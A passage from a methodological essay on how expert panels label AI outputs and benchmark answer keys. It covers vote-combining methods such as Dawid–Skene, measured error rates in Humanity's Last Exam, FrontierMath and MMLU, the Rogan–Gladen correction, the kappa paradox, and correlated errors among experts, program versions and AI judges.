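The researchers then treat these labels as true and calculate each expert's catch rate and false alarm rate. A failed 81 of the 90 "flawed" outputs (90%) and 24 of the 160 "correct" ones (15%). The 48 outputs in each of the "one fails" rows are split equally between B and C, so each failed 66 of the 90 (73%) and 24 of the 160 (15%).

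Next, the researchers use these rates to recalculate the chance that each output is flawed. They start with the odds of a flaw in any output, here 0.36/0.64. For every expert who failed the output, they multiply the odds by the expert's catch rate divided by their false alarm rate. For every expert who passed it, they multiply by the share of flaws the expert misses divided by the share of correct outputs the expert passes. For the 24 outputs that only A failed, this gives

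0.36/0.64 × 0.90/0.15 × (0.27/0.85)² ≈ 0.33

Odds of 0.33 to 1 equal a probability of 25%. These 24 outputs had the label "correct", but in the next round each counts as a quarter flawed and three-quarters correct. The researchers recalculate the experts' rates with these fractions, use the new rates to update the probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In this example, A ends with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, while B and C each end with 60% and 20%. The estimated number of flawed outputs rises from 90 to 100. The algorithm now overrules the majority on 33 outputs. It labels the 24 that only A failed as flawed and the nine that only A passed as correct. If the model's assumptions hold, this reduces the expected number of wrong labels from about 32 to 25.

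The main assumption is that the experts' errors are independent given the true label. Among flawed outputs, for example, C must be no more likely to miss a flaw when B has missed it. If B and C trained together and overlook the same things, the algorithm can rate them as accurate because they agree, and choose their label over A's when A is right. Differences in difficulty also break the assumption, because every expert is more likely to miss a subtle flaw than an obvious one.

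The method also needs enough grades to estimate each expert's accuracy. In First Proof's second round, no referee could have graded more than four solutions. A referee who disagrees with the others on one of four solutions might be careless, or might be the only one who noticed a flaw. Four grades are too few to tell which, though the editors could at least read the referee's reasons.

### When reasonable experts still disagree

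All of these rules assume that there is a right answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for subjects where there may not be one. The researchers wanted reference labels for AI models' answers about the news, including labels for whether an answer was politically neutral.

Experts first label the answers separately, using written standards, and a senior expert settles most disagreements. If experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, Goldfarb and colleagues take this as a sign that its definition is unclear and revise it. They call disagreements with other causes "reasonable pluralism" and refer them to a larger group of experts, who follow the same guidelines. If the larger group can't agree either, it decides by majority vote.

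The procedure handles disagreements according to their cause, which is an improvement on putting them all to a vote. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of graders, and aimed for at least 0.67. On outputs set aside for testing, agreement between two experts was 0.83 on the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 on whether the answer was neutral, and 0.65, just below the target, on which way it leaned politically.

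A larger panel gives a much more stable label only if a large majority of experts hold the same view. Suppose that 55% of all qualified experts would call an answer neutral. A random panel of three would reach the opposite verdict 43% of the time, and a panel of nine would do so 38% of the time. The label would depend largely on who was invited, but it would look the same as one on which all nine had agreed.

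Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single label hides this kind of ambiguity and that an equally qualified panel might produce different labels. In future work, they plan to mark contested cases instead of resolving them all, which would let researchers test whether an AI model can identify contested cases.

The simplest way to keep this information is to publish the number of votes on each side. Anyone can then apply a different rule and see whether the conclusion changes. Aletheia solved six First Proof problems if a majority of the experts is enough and five if they must be unanimous, so most of DeepMind's result doesn't depend on the rule. But a vote of five to two doesn't mean the solution has a 71% chance of being correct. On problem 8, the experts' votes reflected their standards. More votes would give a better estimate of how many mathematicians share each standard, but they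 wouldn't change how complete the proof is.

How researchers decide to add experts also affects the vote. DeepMind consulted at least two mathematicians on each problem, and more when the experts felt less confident. This protects a sound solution from one mistaken objection, but it gives no extra protection against a flaw that the first experts all confidently miss. As with discrepant resolution, having more experts review a random sample of the unanimous cases would help catch such flaws.

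### Dropping the contested outputs

Researchers who build a test set often keep only the outputs on which all the experts agreed. The labels they keep are much more reliable, but the set no longer represents the original task.

The panel of three experts described earlier would agree unanimously on about 562 of the 700 approved outputs, and on average fewer than one of those labels would be wrong. But the experts would split on 38% of the flawed outputs and only 14% of the correct ones. Dropping the split outputs would therefore make the estimate worse even though the labels are cleaner, because the false approval share among the remaining outputs is 17.5%, well below the true 22.9%.

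The loss is greater when contested outputs are harder to judge, as they probably are. Suppose an AI judge is right about 95% of the unanimous outputs and 60% of the contested ones. It would score 95% on the test set but only 88% on all 700 outputs. Each expert would score 100% on the test set, because the researchers removed every output on which any expert dissented.

Barkallah and colleagues built a test set of this kind from the 39 solutions in First Proof's second round. On the organisers' advice, they first discarded all solutions from one system because each contained many errors. They then kept only the solutions that every referee had called essentially flawless or that every referee had found to need major revisions. This left 16 solutions, 13 flawed and three correct.

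They don't name the discarded system, but it was probably Princeton Momus, which had nine of its ten solutions rejected. If so, the editors had failed 13 of the remaining 29 solutions and passed 16. The test set apparently contains all 13 that failed. These include 8A, since its referees disagreed only about how badly it had failed. The test set leaves out 13 of the 16 that passed, including all 11 that needed minor revisions.

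| | Failed by the editors | Passed by the editors | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions from the three systems | 13 | 16 | 45% |
| Solutions in the test set | 13 | 3 | 81% |

A checker that rejected every proof would be correct on 81% of the test set but only 45% of the original 29. Barkallah and colleagues avoid rewarding such a checker by requiring checkers to identify the specific errors that referees found. But the test set contains no proofs with small, easily corrected errors, so it can't show whether a checker would mistake those errors for serious ones. First Proof's referees had needed extra instructions to distinguish the two.

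## Errors in the reference labels and how to correct for them

A panel can agree on a wrong label. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from benchmark answer keys, because other people have rechecked them. An answer key is a set of reference labels. One expert writes each question and its answer, others review them, and researchers then mark every model against the key.

### Three error rates for one exam

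Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. They could submit a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

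The reviewers checked whether each question followed the guidelines but were not expected to verify the whole solution. Filtering out questions that models could answer also raised the share of wrong keys. Suppose contributors try 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 questions with correct keys and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a model that gives the right answer to one of those is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. The real filter was about as severe, since contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to get 13,000 questions past the models.

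In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, estimated that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the estimate came from human review combined with AI analysis. If 3.7 points is one standard error, the sample was about 150 questions and the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points.

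To audit their own benchmark, its creators had students from top US universities solve 200 questions in full. The auditors, the question's author and the organisers then discussed any apparent errors until they all agreed. After removing or revising questions with the kinds of problems they found, the creators audited another 200 and estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, estimated the rate at about 18%. It rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

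| Audit | Questions | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published evidence | 29% |
| Benchmark's creators | Sample of the whole exam | Auditors, author and organisers agree | 15.4% |
| Benchmark's creators | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers, with a reply from the author | 18% |
| Benchmark's creators | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer dissents | 25% |

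The last two rows use the same questions, so the adjudication rule alone accounts for 7 points of the 11-point gap between FutureHouse's figure and the creators' 18%. The other 4 points could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear which rule is better. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI say that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper confirming an answer the others doubted. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own unpublished experiments, so a conflict with the literature doesn't prove the answer key wrong. But letting question authors reply gives them a chance to talk reviewers out of a valid objection, and the benchmark's creators have a reason to prefer a low error rate. All four error rates are too high to ignore when models' scores differ by a few points.

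### Revising the exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then decided which questions could stay unchanged.

If a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and AI models generated further suggestions. In-house experts then chose or combined these, aiming to fix the question without changing what it tested. The researchers attempted this only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle what was correct.

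| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% includes many revisions that corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so it isn't an error rate for the answer key. The scores give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on the whole text-only set. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models in the results table.

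Even some of these corrections are debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips do the two calculations in different ways and round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is right in theory. But an engineer who had seen the real system reject a few drafts might defend the original, so the question may be as much at fault as the answer key.

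### FrontierMath's correction

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its problems range from undergraduate to research level, and each has one exact answer that a program can check. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* and wrote that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about one in 20 problems.

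A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the original estimate of the error rate as 7%. By then, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed 10% to be cautious.

Both figures were far too low. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems thoroughly, and Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers for the easier tiers and the hardest one.

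| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". Scores rose for all models, but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

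The errors distorted conclusions about what models could do. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch pooled many runs of many models and found that at least one run had solved 165 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. It estimated that more attempts would raise the share solved to at most 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond models at the time. Epoch later found errors in 128 problems in these tiers, slightly more than the 125 that no run had solved. These were not necessarily the same problems, since a model can match the key to a badly worded question, but wrong keys could explain much or all of the 20% that Epoch had thought beyond the models.

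### Why expert review missed so much

If errors were as common in the 2024 subsample as in the later set, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight of the problems with errors (5% out of 42%). Their true catch rate may have been higher, because the set of problems changed after 2024 and the 2026 review may have applied a stricter standard, but it was probably still low.

The most likely reason is the time a full check would take. A FrontierMath problem usually takes a specialist hours or days to solve. A reviewer who solved it from scratch would do as much work as a strong contestant, and would have to know the same narrow field. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but the reviewer can then miss the author's mistake. Exact answers make this worse, because if an author overlooks one special case in a long count, the number is wrong even though the method is sound and the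 explanation convincing.

By 2026, AI models could solve many of these problems and supply a cheap second solution. When a model's answer differed from the key, a reviewer could check that specific disagreement, which takes much less time than searching a whole solution for an error that may not exist.

Writers can also catch some of their own mistakes if they have to explain their answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) reports this for a set of 100 research-level questions compiled by 49 mathematicians. Contributors entered a question and an answer, tried the question on five models, and then wrote out a full solution. In several cases, writing the solution led them to correct the answer. Other errors were found when contributors could see each other's questions and the models' replies.

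### Errors that model and key share

When models dispute a reference label, the label is often wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes an audit of MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the answer the models shared was correct in 61 cases.

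When strong models agree with each other and not with the key, the key is usually wrong. But the 63 errors, about 1.2% of the whole set, are only a minimum, because nobody checks the key when a model gives the same wrong answer. This can easily happen, since a model may have learned the same textbook mistake as the person who wrote the question, or may have seen the key during training.

This kind of audit can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 100 of them.

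| | Key is right | Key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the key | 680 | 20 |
| Model differs from the key and is right | 0 | 60 |
| Model differs from the key and is wrong | 220 | 20 |

The model answers 740 of 1,000 questions correctly but matches the key on only 700, so it scores 70%. Experts then examine all 300 disagreements and correct the 80 wrong keys they find. These corrections give the model credit for 60 more answers and raise its score to 76%, two percentage points above its true accuracy of 74%, because it keeps credit for 20 answers that it and the key both got wrong. Correcting only disputed keys can raise this model's score but never lower it, just as discrepant resolution can only raise the agreement between two tests.

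The Leipzig audit was partly of this kind. The authors first revised 12 questions and removed three after an AI review of every question. They then compared the answer key with the models' solutions and corrected four more answers. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. The fourth differed from both the old key and the model's answer, which shows that the authors didn't simply adopt the model's answers. They also re-examined the questions that no model had solved, but that group would not have included questions where a model had matched a wrong key.

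As with discrepant resolution, the remedy is to also check a random sample of the items where the model and the reference label agree. The students who audited Humanity's Last Exam did something similar when they solved every question in their samples, whether or not a model's answer had matched the key.

Zhai and colleagues reduced the problem by having experts review every question. But the experts also had the models' answers as evidence, and a reference answer that several models had matched would have seemed more reliable than it was. This could make the revised scores somewhat too high.

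### Correcting the measured share

Answer keys can be revised one question at a time. There is usually no higher authority to check a re-grading panel's labels, but researchers can still correct the overall error rate if they know how often the experts make mistakes.

The single expert from the comparison of voting rules, who has a catch rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 5%, marks 163 of the 700 approved outputs as flawed, or 23.3%. That is close to the true 22.9% only because the 27 false alarms and 24 missed flaws nearly cancel out.

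They would cancel out exactly if 25% of the outputs were flawed. For an expert with these error rates, the measured share is too high below that point and too low above it. Let C be the catch rate, A the false alarm rate and p the true share of flawed outputs. The share the expert marks as flawed is

m = C × p + A × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (m − A) / (C − A)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here it gives (0.2329 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 22.9%.

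The correction barely moves the figure in this case, but it matters when the same expert grades a much better or much worse set.

| Flawed outputs among 700 | True share | Flaws caught | False alarms | Measured share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5% | 30 | 33 | 9% | 5% |
| 160 | 22.9% | 136 | 27 | 23.3% | 22.9% |
| 350 | 50% | 298 | 18 | 45% | 50% |

In the top row, more than half of the outputs that the expert fails are correct. An expert with a 5% false alarm rate will fail 5% of a perfect set, so the measured failure rate can't fall below 5% however good the model becomes. A developer who fixed 30 of every 35 flaws would therefore find the measured rate disappointingly high.

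The correction applies only to the set as a whole, so the expert's 51 wrong labels are still wrong, and researchers don't know which they are. The correction also doesn't remove partial verification bias, which comes from the choice of which outputs to verify.

### Where the two rates come from

Researchers have to estimate the formula's catch rate and false alarm rate from outputs whose true status they know by some other means. One way is to mix outputs with planted flaws and known good outputs into the outputs the experts grade. The planted flaws have to be about as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier to find, the estimated catch rate will be too high and the corrected share too low.

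Researchers can instead check a random sample of the experts' work against a more reliable source, such as a larger panel with more time or a computer-checked version of the proof. This tests the experts on real flaws, but the more reliable source is expensive and still contains some errors. If the experts err independently, researchers can also use Dawid and Skene's method.

The answer can be quite sensitive to these rates. The table shows what researchers would conclude about the 700 outputs if the expert marked 23.3% of them and the researchers had mismeasured one of the rates.

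| Catch rate used | False alarm rate used | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (true) | 5% (true) | 22.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 20.3% |
| 75% | 5% | 26.1% |
| 85% | 2% | 25.7% |
| 85% | 10% | 17.7% |

A small mistake in the estimated false alarm rate distorts the correction more than a larger mistake in the catch rate, because the set contains far more correct outputs than flawed ones. Studies that plant errors but include no outputs known to be good therefore fail to measure the more important rate.

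Measuring the false alarm rate takes more outputs than researchers might expect. If an expert fails five of 100 known good outputs, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The corrected share would then lie between about 17% and 26%, even if the catch rate were known exactly. The uncorrected share of 23.3% ignores this uncertainty, which is the only reason it looks much more precise.

The correction also increases sampling error. Suppose the expert grades 100 random items from a much larger set and marks 23% of them. The margin of error is about 8 points before the correction and 10 points after it, because the formula divides by 0.8. With a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20%, it would divide by 0.4 and more than double the margin. No formula can make up for how little information such an expert provides.

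Sometimes the corrected share is negative, which is impossible for a real share. For example, if the experts mark only 28 of 700 outputs (4%) and their false alarm rate is supposed to be 5%, the corrected share is −1.25%. Researchers usually report zero in such cases. The negative value may just be due to chance, but it can also mean that the experts were stricter with the test outputs than with the real ones.

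The rates also have to apply to the outputs being corrected. If experts tend to miss the same flaws as the raters did, their catch rate on all flawed outputs will overstate how often they catch flaws in the outputs that raters approved.

### How wrong labels limit scores

Wrong labels also put a ceiling on the score that a good model or judge can reach. Suppose 15% of the answers in a key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will match only the other 85%. It can score higher only by giving some of the key's wrong answers. In general, if e is the share of wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on questions with a sound key, and s the share of the wrong keys that it happens to match,

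score = a × (1 − e) + s × e

On the original FrontierMath, 42% of problems had errors. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong and no model had matched a wrong answer, the highest possible score would have been 58%. Some errors must have been less damaging, but a score of 87% would have been very hard to reach before the correction.

Label errors can cap scores in a way that is easy to mistake for a limit on the models. If scores rise quickly and then level off at 80%, the remaining questions may be too difficult, or their reference answers may be wrong. Reviewing the questions that every strong model gets "wrong" is a quick way to find out, but it is not a complete audit.

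Pass-or-fail labels limit AI judges in the same way. A judge that was right about all 700 approved outputs would score only 92.7% against the expert who made 51 mistakes. A worse judge that had learned to copy the expert, including the mistakes, could score 100%, so developers who chose the judge with the higher score would pick the worse one.

Wrong answer keys also affect measures of confidence. On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Much of the apparent overconfidence probably came from confident, correct answers that had been marked wrong.

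### Differences that labels hide or create

Errors in the answer key often leave rankings unchanged because they lower every model's score by about the same number of points. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath, and the results for Humanity's Last Exam follow the same pattern on the full set of text-only questions.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
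|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

No model overtook another on the full set, but some of the gaps changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, and Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 to 2.4. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen's gain was not unusually large. The models tested are now several generations old. The table is good evidence that an answer key can contain enough errors to change every score by 8 to 12 points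 and still rank the models correctly.

That is less reassuring when the models are close in accuracy. Suppose one model answers 99% of questions correctly and another 95%, and 15% of the keys are wrong. If neither matches a wrong key, they score 84.2% and 80.8%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.4. If the weaker model also matches a quarter of the wrong keys, perhaps because it trained on text with the same mistakes, its score rises to 84.5% and it appears better.

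Expert panels shrink differences in the same way. When experts have the same error rates for two sets of outputs, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. With rates of 85% and 5%, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8. Researchers would need about 50% more outputs to detect it with the same confidence.

Experts may also find one model's flaws harder to see than another's, which is the more serious problem for a study of misleading models. Suppose two models each have 160 flawed outputs among 700 approved ones. Experts catch 85% of the first model's flaws but only 60% of the second's, which are subtler, and they wrongly mark 5% of each model's correct outputs as flawed. In total, they mark 163 of the first model's outputs and 123 of the second's. The second model therefore appears more reliable, with a measured flaw rate of 17.6%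 against 23.3%, although the true rates are equal.

The same weakness can hide a real difference between models. If the second model had 240 flawed outputs among its 700 and experts caught 58% of them, they would mark about 162 outputs as flawed. The two models would look the same, although 34% of the second model's approved outputs were flawed, compared with 23% of the first's.

Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one catch rate for both models doesn't solve this. In the case where both have 160 flawed outputs, using a catch rate of 85% for each gives estimates of 22.9% for the first model and 15.7% for the second, so the false difference grows. Using 60% for the second gives 22.9% for both. Researchers therefore need to measure the experts' error rates separately for each model, using test flaws that resemble that model's real ones.

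## How experts can agree and all be wrong

Agreement between experts shows that they grade consistently, but they may be making the same mistakes. Suppose two experts grade the 700 approved outputs in the running example. Both catch the same 80 of the 160 flawed outputs and miss the other 80, and neither flags a sound output as flawed. They agree on every output, so Cohen's kappa is 1, but their labels give a false approval share of 11.4% instead of the true 22.9%.

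Suppose two better experts each catch 85% of the flaws and wrongly fail 5% of the correct outputs, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree on 87% of the outputs and have a kappa of 0.63. A researcher who chose the pair with the higher kappa would get the pair that misses half the flaws.

### Kappa and the share of flawed outputs

Kappa can also change even when the experts' accuracy stays the same. The table shows how kappa would change if the second pair of experts graded sets with different shares of flawed outputs.

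| Share flawed | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 50.5% | 0.65 |
| 22.9% | 86.8% | 64.3% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 89.7% | 83.6% | 0.37 |
| 1% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 0.12 |

As flaws become rarer, the experts agree more often but kappa falls, because chance agreement rises faster than actual agreement. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox can also arise when one grader strongly favours one verdict.

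*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. Both passed 52 dogs and both failed one, so they agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then changed the numbers so that both examiners passed 27 dogs and both failed 26. Agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

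The low kappa does contain some information, because the examiners agreed on only one of the eight dogs that at least one of them failed. Similarly, in the table above, when 1% of outputs are flawed, only about 15% of the outputs that an expert fails are really flawed. But a lower kappa doesn't mean that the experts have become less accurate, so researchers shouldn't compare kappas from two models with very different flaw rates.

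### When a majority is worse than one expert

Shared mistakes can also make a vote counterproductive. The earlier calculation for a panel of three assumed that each expert missed 15% of flaws independently of the others. Suppose instead that the experts always catch four-fifths of the flaws, but each has a 75% chance of missing any flaw in the remaining fifth. Each expert still misses 15% of flaws on average (0.2 × 0.75). A majority misses

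0.2 × (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³) = 16.9%

| An output fails if | Flaws missed, independent errors | Flaws missed, errors concentrated on one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| A single expert objects (no panel) | 15% | 15% |
| At least two of three object | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Any of three objects | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| All three object | 38.6% | 19.7% |

Voting helps when each expert is more likely to be right than wrong about an output. On the hard flaws each expert is usually wrong, so a majority is wrong more often than a single expert. In the running example, 32 of the 160 flawed outputs have a hard flaw. One expert misses 24 of them on average, while a majority of three misses 27. Adding experts makes this worse, and a majority of nine would miss about 30.

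The panel would still appear more reliable. If the experts' false alarms remain independent, kappa for any two of them is 0.75, up from 0.63 when all their errors are independent. If the panel fails an output whenever any expert objects, it still misses fewer flaws, but it also fails 14.3% of correct outputs, as before.

### Approved flaws are harder to catch

Experts who re-grade approved outputs see a disproportionate number of hard-to-spot flaws, because ordinary raters have already removed many of the easy ones. Suppose half of the 400 flawed outputs in the running example have easy flaws and half have hard ones. Raters approve 20% of the outputs with easy flaws and 60% of those with hard ones. Experts catch 90% of easy flaws and 50% of hard ones.

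| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flawed outputs | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Flawed outputs that raters approve | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Approved flaws that experts catch | 36 | 60 | 96 |

The experts would catch 70% of all the flaws but only 60% of those that raters approved.

Planted flaws can hide this drop. If seven-eighths of them were easy, researchers would measure a catch rate of 85%. If the true rate is 60%, a Rogan–Gladen correction that assumes 85% gives a false approval share of 15.7% instead of 22.9%, as in the earlier comparison of two models.

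Breast screening offers a rough check on how much harder it is to detect cases that another expert has missed, because two radiologists often read the same mammogram. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms for which neither reader knew the other's verdict. Of 866 cancers, including those diagnosed between screenings, the first reader found 616, or 71%. The second found only 82 of the 250 that the first had missed, or 33%. Both readers came from the same team of 13 radiologists, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

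Some of the 250 cancers, however, may not have been visible at the time. Doctors diagnosed 162 of them between screenings, and *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews in which only 20–25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram. If that was true here, the first reader found about 83% of the visible cancers and the second found about 66% of the rest. The second reader still did worse on the cancers the first had missed, but the difference is much smaller.

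### Why agreement can't supply the truth

Dawid and Skene's method is a latent class model, a type of model that infers experts' accuracy from how often they agree. The basic versions assume that experts' errors are independent given the true label. This assumption fails in the panel with concentrated errors, where an expert misses 15% of flaws overall but 75% of the flaws that a colleague has missed.

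If the panel of three grades the 700 approved outputs, with concentrated misses and independent false alarms, the expected verdicts are as follows.

| Experts who fail the output | Outputs |
|---|---|
| All three | 129 |
| Two | 8 |
| One | 87 |
| None | 476 |

A basic latent class model fits these counts perfectly, but its estimates are wrong.

| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 85% | 99% |
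| False alarm rate | 5% | 6% |
| Share of outputs that are flawed | 22.9% | 18.8% |

All three experts fail the outputs with easy-to-spot flaws, so the model estimates that they catch almost all flaws. Usually at most one expert fails an output with a hard-to-spot flaw, so the model classifies most of these outputs as correct and the lone objections as false alarms.

With only three experts, researchers can't detect this mistake from the verdicts alone. The verdicts can combine in eight ways, but the shares of those combinations must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. The model has seven unknowns (three catch rates, three false alarm rates and the share of flawed outputs), so estimating them leaves no data to test its assumption.

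*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that researchers decide in advance which medical tests are dependent, based on how the tests work. For a grading panel, this might mean allowing for dependence between two experts who trained together.

Researchers can build dependence into the model. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tested one way to do this with simulated data. The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* suggest that allowing for dependence among diseased people is worthwhile even when researchers are unsure it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. They also suggest that a model that wrongly assumes independence is still much better than treating one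 imperfect test as perfect. But if every expert always misses a certain kind of flaw, the flawed outputs get the same verdicts as correct ones, and no model can separate them without other information.

### Programs that fail together

Some of the clearest evidence that people working separately make the same mistakes comes from software. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions would fail independently.

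Twenty-seven programmers, students at two universities, each wrote a version of the same program from the same specification, without communicating. The researchers ran each version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in certain geometric calculations.

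*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems, using 48 AI-written versions that had passed 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

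Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a vote of three. But if failures had been independent, a vote of three would have failed less than once on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) reports a similar shortfall across 224 programming problems, where votes of three achieved only 43% of the improvement possible under independence.

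These studies are about writing programs, not grading them, and Knight and Leveson's programmers were students. But unlike most studies of expert panels, these studies have a source of truth separate from the program versions.

### Errors that AI judges share

Researchers often use AI judges to get a cheap second opinion, but several judges may add little to one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. In their main panel of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. For n judges with average correlation ρ, a standard approximation of the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

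n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. A panel of three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and was equivalent to only 1.4. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3%.

Some of these shared errors may really be mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, three judges who all give the right answer appear to share an error. This inflates the error correlation most for accurate judges, who make few errors of their own.

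High agreement with people doesn't rule out shared errors among AI judges. In *CulturalRiddles (2026)*, two AI judges marked answers to riddles and agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, with kappas of about 0.8 on whether an answer was correct. Yet the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* compared language models with a different kind of AI judge, counting disagreements with human raters as errors. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Possible reasons include unwritten conventions that the human raters followed and similar training among the judges.

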